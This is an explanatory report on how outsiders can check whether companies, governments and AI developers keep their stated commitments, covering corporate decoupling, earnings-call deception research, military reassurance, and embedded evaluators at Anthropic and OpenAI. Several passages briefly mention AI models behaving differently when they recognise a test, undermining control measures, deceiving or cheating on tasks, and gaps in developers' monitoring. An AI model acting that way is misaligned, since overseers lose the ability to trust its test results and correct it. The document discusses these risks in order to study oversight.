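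A company can leave a buyback unfinished without breaking a promise, because buyback plans set a number of shares but no timetable, and the company might need the cash for something better. Some commitments in safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's commitment to resource its framework, specify neither an amount nor a date. Outsiders therefore can't show that OpenAI has broken that commitment, but they also can't draw much reassurance from it.

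Researchers disagree about whether decoupling involves deceit. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) describe one school that sees it as a convenient arrangement in which outsiders choose to ignore what happens inside the company, and another that sees it as calculated deception by managers who would lose out if they carried out the policy. The buyback results fit the deception view fairly well, because the gap was wider where managers had more power to protect their own interests. But the buyback study measured purchases, not intentions, so it can't show that any particular board planned to mislead investors.

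Some researchers also use the term for a gap between means and ends, where an organisation follows its policy but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. The Hugging Face attack is arguably an example, because OpenAI's monitoring plan had left out the models responsible. Checking whether a developer follows its policy would not reveal such a gap.

The finding about chief executives suggests a more practical check, asking who could force managers to carry out the policy. At OpenAI the board could, so the company's continuity claims depend heavily on whether the board would overrule the chief executive.

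### Language on earnings calls

Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, looked for signs of deception in how executives talk. They studied 29,663 transcripts of calls, held between September 2003 and May 2007, in which executives discussed their quarterly results with investors. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later had to make a serious enough correction to the accounts discussed in it.

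The researchers used four definitions of "serious enough". The loosest included corrections that came with a late filing or a change of auditor, and covered about 14% of the calls. The strictest required the US securities regulator to have charged the company or its executives with fraud or a material misstatement, and covered less than 2%. The researchers then used a statistical model to look for differences in 19 features of the language, including pronouns, emotional words and hesitations, and tested the model on calls they had not used to build it.

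On deceptive calls, both chief executives and finance chiefs referred more often to what everybody supposedly knows, with phrases such as "you know". Chief executives also used extreme positive words such as "fantastic" more often and words expressing anxiety less often.

These differences exist on average, but they are of little use for judging a single call. Given one deceptive call and one truthful call, the model picked the deceptive one between 57% and 67% of the time, depending on the definition and on which executive was speaking. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best result was for finance chiefs under the strictest definition. Suppose someone used that version to flag the most suspicious tenth of 10,000 calls, of which 172 were deceptive:

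Deceptive calls flagged: 27.3% × 172 ≈ 47

Truthful calls flagged: 9.7% × 9,828 ≈ 953

Share of flags that are right: 47 ÷ (47 + 953) ≈ 5%

About 19 of every 20 accusations would be false, and the model would miss 125 of the 172 deceptive calls. Predicting accounting fraud is very hard, though, and Larcker and Zakolyukina's model did at least as well as most of the models based on financial figures they compared it with.

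The individual cues are weaker still. In a chief executive's call of typical length, an extra 29 phrases like "you know" roughly doubled the odds that the call was deceptive, but the average call contained only about six. The labeling of calls as deceptive or truthful is also uncertain, because the researchers assumed that the executives knew the accounts were wrong, and any lie that nobody uncovered counts as truthful.

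All of this applies even more to AI developers' press statements. Larcker and Zakolyukina excluded any executive who spoke fewer than 150 words on a call, and the typical chief executive spoke about 2,900. OpenAI's denial that it had disbanded its Preparedness team was two sentences long, and companies usually draft such replies with care. An outsider who thinks a spokesperson sounds evasive should ignore the tone and check the facts the statement leaves out.

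### Audits, sample sizes and share prices

The earnings-call research was possible because someone eventually established the facts. Auditors check a listed company's accounts, companies publish corrections, and a regulator can punish false statements to investors. Nobody routinely publishes a correction when an AI developer misdescribes how it applies its safety framework. A researcher who collected a hundred continuity claims would therefore struggle to tell which were true, even years later.

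There are also too few AI developers to measure a rate. If their goals disappeared as often as the 2020 climate targets did, about two of the seven developers in Zhu's study would have let one lapse, but there would still be about a 7% chance (0.69 to the seventh power) that none had. The percentages from other industries can show that something happens often enough to be worth checking, but not how likely it is at OpenAI or Google.

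Share prices are a poor substitute for that missing evidence. Investors overlooked the edits described in *Lazy Prices* although they had money at stake. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, found in a sample of over 400 corporations that symbolic actions could raise share prices and head off more substantial reforms. According to later work that Westphal and Zajac cite, investors kept rewarding buyback plans even as evidence accumulated that companies weren't completing them. Investors' reactions may also depend on current beliefs about good management. Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008) describes how their response to buyback announcements went from negative to positive in the mid-1980s as those beliefs changed. If prices are this unreliable on financial matters, a steady share price after an AI developer's announcement is little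 evidence that its safety policy is intact.

### WhatsApp and Facebook

When Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for about $19 billion in February 2014, WhatsApp told its users that nothing would change for them. Facebook also needed approval from the European Commission, which reviews large mergers. According to Pfeifle's *EU Commission fines Facebook 110M euros*, the Commission asked whether Facebook would be able to match its users' accounts with WhatsApp accounts reliably and automatically. Facebook said it would not, and the Commission cleared the purchase.

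In August 2016 WhatsApp published new terms that allowed it to link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. Outsiders could not tell from the terms whether Facebook's 2014 answer had been false when given or had become out of date as the technology improved.

The Commission, which had the power to investigate, concluded that automatic matching had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this, according to Advanced Television's *Facebook €110m fine for ‘misleading EU’ on Whatsapp deal* (2017). In May 2017 it fined the company €110 million. This was the first fine for incorrect or misleading information under the 2004 merger rules, according to European Sources Online's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017).

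Facebook said the errors were not intentional. That is possible, because some employees may know what a system can do while the people answering a regulator don't. The Commission's finding shows the company had the right information, but not that anyone decided to withhold it.

The fine did not undo the merger. It was well under 1% of the purchase price, and Facebook paid it almost three years after winning approval. By the earlier reasoning about costly signals, a penalty that small would do little to discourage a false answer from a company for which the deal was worth billions, though the damage to Facebook's reputation with regulators may have hurt it more than the fine did.

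The Commission had asked what Facebook could do, and Facebook's answer did not promise anything about what it would do. When a company says it is unable to do something, that can stop being true without the company breaking a commitment. AI developers make similar statements when they say that a safeguard is unnecessary because a model lacks some dangerous skill. An outsider should ask the developer to also state what it will do once a model has the skill.

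### Streams and the move to Google

DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014, worked with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, to develop Streams, an app that warned hospital staff when a patient's test results showed signs of acute kidney injury. In the spring of 2016, New Scientist reported that their agreement gave DeepMind access to the records of about 1.6 million patients. When this raised concern, DeepMind stressed that it operated independently of Google and that patient data would never be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services.

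In July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that the Royal Free had broken the law in the way it originally supplied the records to DeepMind, partly because it had not told patients enough. The ruling did not address the promise about Google.

In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. The change ended the outside panel that DeepMind had appointed to scrutinise its health work. The move was complete by September 2019, when hospitals transferred their contracts to Google.

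DeepMind itself announced the move but did not present it as a reversal, though critics saw it as one. Julia Powles, a legal scholar who had studied the Royal Free agreement, said that DeepMind had promised never to connect people's health data to Google and was now doing so. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data and that no contract would move without the hospital's consent.

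Both had a point, because the 2016 assurance contained several promises. The promise that DeepMind's health work would be independent of Google did not hold after the move. Streams became a Google service, so on an ordinary reading the promise about "products or services" did not hold either. The promise about accounts may well have held, since nobody has shown publicly that Google linked patients' records to their Google accounts. A fair record would mark the first two as reversed and the third as unresolved.

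The assurance was weak from the start because it depended on a separation that Google, as the owner, could end at any time. DeepMind's managers may have been sincere in 2016. When a subsidiary, a safety team or an oversight panel vouches for a policy, an outsider should find out who could abolish it. The hospitals had more protection than their patients because Google needed the hospitals' agreement to take over their contracts, while patients had only the public promise.

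## How military reassurances are given and judged

The European Commission eventually established what Facebook's staff had known in 2014 and fined the company for its answer. A government that doubts another government's assurance has no such authority to turn to, and misjudging the assurance can lead to war. Political scientists have therefore studied closely how governments decide whether to believe a rival that acquires a new weapon and says its intentions have not changed.

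### Why a new weapon strains an old assurance

Weapons usually outlast the intentions behind them. A leader may sincerely mean to use a new missile only for defence, but a successor, or the same leader in a crisis, could use it to attack. A rival that believes the leader still has to plan for that. It also has little reason to believe the leader, because a government planning an attack would give the same assurance.

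John Mearsheimer and other "offensive realists" conclude that states have to assume the worst about each other. If so, two states that only want to be left alone can arm against each other out of fear, which is called the security dilemma.

Robert Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) distinguishes signals from indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic note or a promise not to invade, gets its meaning from an understanding between sender and receiver, and a deceiver can send one as easily as an honest government. An index is evidence that observers believe is tied to what the sender can do or wants to do, so the sender can't easily fake it. One example is whether an army has stockpiled the fuel and bridging equipment it would need for an invasion.

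However, how an observer reads an index depends on the observer's theory. Yarhi-Milo gives the example of social unrest. A rival state is unlikely to stage riots to mislead anyone, but observers will treat riots there as a warning only if they think governments start wars to distract angry citizens. An index can also stop working once the sender knows that others rely on it. For example, a government that knows its rivals are counting fuel depots can hide the fuel.

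Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, used a mathematical model to work out when distrustful states can reassure each other through costly signals. In the model, a trustworthy state would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than exploit it, while an untrustworthy state would rather exploit it. Kydd's main result is that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if they will take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states will.

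A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the size of the risk matters. A state is considering giving up some missiles and thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will make a similar concession. If the rival does, a trustworthy state gains 40 points, while an untrustworthy one gains only 15 because it wanted to exploit the rival's trust and has given up some of the means to do so.

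Expected gain for a trustworthy state: 40% × 40 = 16

Expected gain for an untrustworthy state: 40% × 15 = 6

If the rival doesn't respond, either state is left less secure. There is a 60% chance of that:

| Security lost if the rival doesn't respond | Expected loss | Trustworthy state | Untrustworthy state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | Gives up the missiles | Gives up the missiles |
| 20 | 12 | Gives up the missiles | Refuses |
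| 40 | 24 | Refuses | Refuses |

Only the middle gesture helps the rival tell a trustworthy state from an untrustworthy one. The small gesture risks so little that an untrustworthy state would make it too, and the large one is too dangerous even for a trustworthy state. If the chance of a response falls to 20%, a trustworthy state will also refuse the middle gesture, because its expected gain is 8 and its expected loss is 16. It would still make a smaller gesture that risked 8 points, which an untrustworthy state would not. In this example, at least, a trustworthy state needs to make a smaller gesture when mistrust is deeper.

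Some scholars think that peaceful states should always be able to find a gesture of the right size. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of its predicted effects. This is evidence against the view that reassurance is hopeless, although participants playing for small stakes have much less to fear from a wrong guess than governments do.

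### Whether the public punishes a broken word

A leader who makes a public commitment relies on others to punish them for breaking it. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) tested for this punishment with experiments in public opinion surveys. Respondents read about a president facing a foreign crisis and judged how the president had handled it. They disapproved more of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who stayed out from the start. The penalty appeared under a wide range of conditions and grew as the president escalated further before retreating. Respondents explained their disapproval by citing the president's inconsistency, damaged credibility and incompetence.

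Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubt that this happens much outside surveys. A survey tells respondents directly about the broken threat, which news coverage may not do. Snyder and Borghard reviewed crises since 1945, including 54 that involved the United States, and studied in detail the four that looked most favourable to the theory.

British voters do not seem to have punished Prime Minister Anthony Eden for backing down in the Suez crisis of 1956, although it should have been an easy case for finding such punishment. Britain and France issued a clear ultimatum, giving Egypt and Israel twelve hours to pull back from the Suez Canal and demanding that Egypt let their troops occupy positions along it. Egypt refused. The two countries bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, but stopped within days when the United States threatened to cut off Britain's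 access to credit. A few days later, 53% of Britons agreed with Eden's handling of the situation. In September, only 34% had wanted an ultimatum and 49% had opposed one, so many people were presumably relieved when he backed down. Eden resigned in January for health reasons, perhaps also under mild pressure from hawks in his party, but the Conservatives enlarged their majority at the next election.

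The Iran hostage crisis hurt President Jimmy Carter politically. But 58% of Americans already wanted stronger action in January 1980, three months before Carter threatened military force to free the hostages. Snyder and Borghard conclude that voters punished Carter for a policy they thought weak. Snyder and Borghard also found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader merely for failing to carry out a threat.

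They also found that leaders rarely make threats so specific that they can't back out. Leaders prefer to warn of "grave consequences", and can later say that circumstances have changed. In a survey experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, the penalty for backing down was much smaller when the president could point to new information. Similarly, AI developers can usually point to a new model or a new competitor when they drop a commitment.

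Snyder and Borghard studied threats, and their results may not apply to promises of restraint. The public often avoids a war when a leader abandons a threat, but it faces more risk when a developer abandons a safeguard. Still, their evidence suggests that audiences care more about the result than about consistency. If so, customers who like a new product may forgive a broken safety promise, and the penalty meant to make the promise believable will be small.

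### What leaders and intelligence services look at

In a 2013 article, *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Yarhi-Milo studied how governments judged their adversaries' intentions. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and interviews with former officials to examine three cases: Britain's view of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union, and the second Reagan administration's view of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. She asked whether observers relied on costly actions, on military strength, or on whatever their own beliefs and jobs led them to notice.

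Gorbachev's actions should have been convincing. He accepted unequal cuts in medium-range missiles in 1987, announced a withdrawal from Afghanistan in 1988, and proposed competitive elections at home. By the spring of 1988, Reagan, who had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", was persuaded. But he also relied on evidence that required little sacrifice from Gorbachev. He cited his impressions from their four summits, and was struck that people whose names he had privately given Gorbachev began to receive exit permits.

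Reagan's former defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had watched the same events without changing his mind. In 1990 he wrote that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal meant that Moscow had "given up its long-term aggressive designs". Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, held just as firmly to a more benign view of the Soviets. He didn't treat even their 1979 invasion of Afghanistan as evidence of expansionist aims.

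American intelligence agencies, by contrast, disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted, but all of them judged its intentions by its military strength. Yarhi-Milo attributes this to expertise, because an organisation that spends most of its effort counting missiles will tend to use those counts to answer other questions too. The reasoning was sometimes circular. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then used the estimates to infer those intentions.

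The British case shows that both methods can fail badly, though Yarhi-Milo doesn't try to establish who was right. Neville Chamberlain relied on personal meetings with Hitler until March 1939, when Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands and Chamberlain wrote that Hitler had "thrown all of his assurances to the wind". Britain's military chiefs counted weapons instead. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939.

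Prior beliefs also affect how ordinary people read a costly signal. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. The people who became more trusting were mostly those who had needed the least reassurance, so the signal drove opinions further apart.

Discussing the evidence with others may not help. In a large experiment, Kertzer and co-authors compared how groups and individuals assessed an adversary's resolve, its willingness to stand firm. Groups started with higher estimates and changed their minds less when they received new information. A board or parliamentary committee that forms a view of a developer at its first meeting may be slow to change it, whether later evidence favours the developer or not.

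### Replicator and the directive on autonomous weapons

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a program to field autonomous systems cheap enough to lose in combat. The goal was "multiple thousands" of them within 18 to 24 months, to offset China's advantage in numbers. Hicks said the Pentagon would do this while "remaining steadfast to our responsible and ethical approach to AI and autonomous systems".

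That approach rests mainly on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and Hicks reissued in January 2023. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action needs approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, unless it belongs to an exempt category. The directive doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

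Hicks's assurance was accurate about the text, since Replicator needed no change to the directive. What the text requires in practice is less certain, because "appropriate" can cover very different amounts of attention. Suppose that one operator supervises 20 drones and that each proposes a target every ten minutes:

20 drones × 6 targets an hour = 120 decisions an hour, or 30 seconds for each

200 drones × 6 targets an hour = 1,200 decisions an hour, or 3 seconds for each

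The numbers are invented, and many Replicator systems may never choose targets. But a program meant to field thousands of systems puts pressure on the part of the policy that the directive leaves to judgment.

Defenders of the policy can point out that the Pentagon published its rules more than a decade before Replicator, and that the senior review applies no matter how many systems it buys. Human Rights Watch and other groups that want a treaty on autonomous weapons object that the directive doesn't guarantee meaningful human control. Both sides describe the directive correctly but disagree about whether review by officials is an adequate substitute for a fixed limit.

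The directive also lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review for urgent military need. Hicks held that post in 2023, so the official who vouched for the policy could also suspend part of it. Nothing suggests that she misused this power. Still, her assurance could last only as long as her tenure, which ended in January 2025. A new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, later took over Replicator's work.

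The text remained in place after both changes. In February 2026, two and a half years after Hicks's announcement, OpenAI published contract terms that cite the January 2023 edition of the directive. The Pentagon can reissue the directive without a vote in Congress, so anyone relying on it should check the date of the current edition. The defence act for 2024 makes a silent change harder by requiring the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. This notice covers the wording, but an outsider would also need the results of the senior reviews to know whether officials still apply the directive the same way.

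### The W76-2 and two meanings of "threshold"

The W76-2 is a less powerful version of a nuclear warhead that American submarines carry on Trident missiles. The Pentagon announced it in its Nuclear Posture Review of February 2018. Officials worried that Russia might use a small nuclear weapon in a regional war, expecting the United States to hesitate. The American warheads that could arrive quickly were too destructive for a proportionate reply. According to the review, the new options would raise rather than "lower the nuclear threshold".

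Supporters and critics were partly talking about different countries' thresholds for using nuclear weapons. Supporters meant Russia's, because Russia has less reason to use a nuclear weapon first if it expects a matching response. Critics were more worried about the US threshold, because a president might find it easier to order the use of a smaller weapon. The W76-2 could have both effects at once, in which case the review's claim would hold only for Russia.

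Jim Mattis, then defence secretary, told Congress that any nuclear weapon used at any time would be "a strategic game-changer". This supports the official position because it suggests the Pentagon did not see a small nuclear strike as a minor step. But critics can reply that if every nuclear strike is equally momentous, a smaller warhead adds little. Supporters could answer that deterrence depends on what Russia believes, whatever an American official thinks.

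The political scientist Vipin Narang raised a more practical objection, that Russia couldn't tell whether an incoming Trident missile carried large warheads or the small one until it exploded. Russia might therefore respond to a limited strike as if it were the start of a full attack. In 2020 Russia's foreign ministry warned that it would treat any attack with a submarine-launched ballistic missile as nuclear aggression. The ministry had an interest in discouraging the weapon, so its warning alone doesn't show how Russia would respond, but Russia would still have difficulty telling the warheads apart.

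The same review also changed the wording about the threshold for nuclear use. The United States had previously said it would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances". The 2018 review kept that phrase but added that such circumstances could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", so a reader who checked only for the familiar phrase would have missed the change. Officials presented the addition as a clarification, while critics saw it as widening the range of reasons to use nuclear weapons.

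The Pentagon confirmed in February 2020 that the Navy had fielded the warhead. The Pentagon's head of policy, John Rood, said it would show adversaries that limited nuclear use offered no advantage. Adam Smith, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, called the deployment "misguided and dangerous". The warhead later passed from the government that gave the assurance to that of Joe Biden, who had opposed the weapon as a candidate. His administration's 2022 review kept it.

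Nobody has used a W76-2, but that proves little about either threshold. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a few more years without nuclear use would be likely even if the warhead had made such use somewhat more probable. For the same reason, the absence of a disaster after an AI developer loosens a safeguard is weak evidence that the change was safe.

### What carries over to AI developers

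Both military cases show why it helps to ask whose behaviour an assurance describes. "This model does not raise the risk of a cyberattack" could refer to what the developer's customers can do with the model, what a thief could do after stealing it, or what the model might do on its own. A developer could have good evidence for one of these and none for the others.

Outsiders can also look for indices, such as whether a developer has delayed a launch because a safety test ran late. Such a delay is better evidence of how the developer applies its policy than anything in the launch announcement, particularly if outsiders learn of it from a customer's contract or a supplier's schedule. Jervis's warning also applies, because if outsiders start to reward delays, developers will have a reason to announce launch dates they never expected to meet.

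Weinberger and Vance show how observers can go wrong. A critic who dismisses a training pause as publicity, but would have called the lack of a pause reckless, has stopped learning from the evidence, and so has an admirer who excuses every weakening of safety policy as realism. Observers can also fall into circular reasoning much like that in the intelligence estimates. Someone who assumes a developer is careless may read a missing test result as a skipped test, then cite the skipped test as proof of carelessness.

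Private briefings deserve particular caution. Reagan and Chamberlain both trusted their impressions of a foreign leader, but only Reagan's served him well. A journalist or legislator who leaves a meeting convinced that a chief executive is sincere has learned something about the executive's manner, and perhaps their beliefs, but very little about how many safety tests the company ran.

The comparison with states has limits. In Kydd's model, a state hesitates to make a reassuring gesture because its rival might attack it. A developer that shows its test records to a regulator runs no comparable risk, so it has less excuse for refusing. The model fits relations between developers better, because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to one that doesn't.

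Assuming the worst also makes less sense with a company than with a rival state, because misplaced trust can get a state invaded, while a customer can often just cancel the contract. But for the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover, the public is more like the threatened state, because it can't back out after the harm is done.

The largest difference between states and AI developers is how a false assurance can be exposed. A government can classify its war plans and imprison officials who reveal them, and no foreign court can order it to hand them over. The law can compel an AI developer to produce documents, and its employees can resign, talk to regulators or join a competitor. A false assurance is therefore riskier for a developer than for a state, provided that the law is enforced and the employees are free to speak.

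## Confirmation from evaluators, staff and regulators

Evaluators given access by a developer, its own employees, and officials who can demand its records all see information that the developer doesn't publish. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, for example, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which expressed more uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, and included the remark that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence may well have been true, but it expressed more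 confidence than Anthropic had.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Comparing versions of a policy can show whether the wording of a threshold has changed, but not whether a model has crossed it.

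| Source | What it can confirm | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator working inside the company | Which tests the developer ran, which activity it monitored, what its private reports contain | The developer agrees the scope and can redact evidence |
| Current or former employee | How managers read a clause, and what staff asked for and didn't get | A partial view, confidentiality duties, sometimes a grievance |
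| Regulator or court | Internal documents and sworn testimony | Slow, needs a legal ground, may publish nothing |

Testing a finished model from outside can't replace any of these. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and depend on the company's procedures, such as how it ensures that monitoring covers every deployment. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to do embedded work when it published the paper, but the Hugging Face attack supports the conclusion.

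### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify, among other things, "adherence to safety practices and commitments", which is close to what someone needs to check a claim that safety policy is unchanged. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

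Anthropic announced the arrangement, which began with METR, on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026) stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, but Anthropic can require redactions, which it described as narrow. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

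Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let an evaluator see the material and publish conclusions.

Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much the public might still not see. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is hard to call narrow. But the work had started in August, so its terms may predate the October announcement.

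Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of a benchmark index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic had understated its earlier scores or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' were. Without knowing what else METR saw, readers can't tell which explanation is right or how much weight to give the overall estimate.

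METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether a finding depended on it. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This protection is valuable because readers at least know where the gaps are.

A British parliamentary committee then asked for the missing parts. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company would not supply the unredacted report or the omitted information, since it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. For now, outsiders are relying on METR's judgment rather than Anthropic's account. That is an improvement, since METR has much less to gain from a favourable answer, but outsiders still cannot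 check the account themselves.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the means of controlling them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
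| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access; a second study, of monitoring, is only preliminarily agreed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

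Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its conditions in the most detail. OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides on any request for further access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and received. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that executives don't resolve.

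*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms for handling what OpenAI employees tell it. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. It can also ask assessors to delay publication, which matters when the claim that safety policy is unchanged concerns a launch that is days away.

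NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported complaints from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, that the assessments were very narrow in scope, only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation.

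OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A company also has ordinary reasons not to show outsiders every private message. But internal messages are where an evaluator would be most likely to find staff arguing about what "halt further development" means, so excluding them makes the evaluation much less informative on this question.

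Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but points out that it doesn't meet Altman's September pledge. Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and didn't mention the pledge. A record of promises should list the pledge as not yet kept. It had no deadline, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

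The new terms improve on the old ones. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything, and made the agreement's terms confidential. A year later, assessors can tell the public what restrictions they work under, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency".

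### Whether the evaluators are independent

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and its only authority over Anthropic comes from access that Anthropic can take away.

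The last objection is the hardest to answer, because an evaluator that may lose its access has a reason to be polite even if it takes no money. On the other points, METR's conduct since then counts in its favour. It took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration study, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. By August it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, which makes it less dependent on any one company. Its staff have publicly reported finding new vulnerabilities in the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI. Its review of the August Risk Report was not lenient towards Anthropic either.

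Evaluators can also earn trust by showing their evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that readers should be able to form their own view without relying on an evaluator's judgment calls. Published evidence also exposes evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to developers. Cotra doubts that "verifying" developers' safety claims makes much sense yet, because most are too imprecise to prove or disprove. That is a fair objection for claims that a model is safe, but it applies less to a claim such as "we monitored every training run", which an evaluator with the logs could check in days.

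### What to look for in an evaluator's report

- The scope. The report should state the question the evaluator set out to answer, who chose it, and which models, dates and teams it covered.
- The access. Reading a summary that the developer wrote isn't the same as searching its logs. A good report lists the requests that the developer refused. Transluce will describe its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make reports easier to compare.
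- The funding. Payment isn't disqualifying, and OpenAI offers it to all its outside assessors without making it depend on the result. Equity, future contracts and talk of a takeover matter too. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.
- The right to publish. It matters who had the last word on redactions, whether the developer could delay the report, and whether the evaluator could disclose that it had been overruled.
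- Whether the evaluator examined compliance with the policy at all.

Outside evaluations can easily miss whether a developer is complying with its safety policy. METR measured the speed of Anthropic's research in its November study and reviewed one section of a Risk Report. OpenAI's four assessors are studying how models behave and how well the company detects that behavior. Their findings may expose a breach, but none of these evaluators has been assigned to audit compliance with a safety framework clause by clause. The presence of independent evaluators inside a company therefore doesn't show that its policy is unchanged.

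Even a compliance check proves only as much as its sample allows. Suppose that a policy requires monitoring of every training run, and an evaluator picks 60 runs at random and finds that all of them had it:

If 95% of all runs had monitoring, the chance of this result is 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5%

If 99% had it, the chance is 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 55%

The clean result from the 60 runs makes 95% coverage unlikely but is consistent with 99%. In a company with 10,000 runs, 99% coverage would leave 100 unwatched. The calculation doesn't apply if the developer picked the 60 runs itself. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, is similarly cautious and says expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

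### Evidence from staff

Employees can know things that evaluators didn't think to ask about. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report problems, if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Since the act requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, reporting a breach of a framework can be protected.

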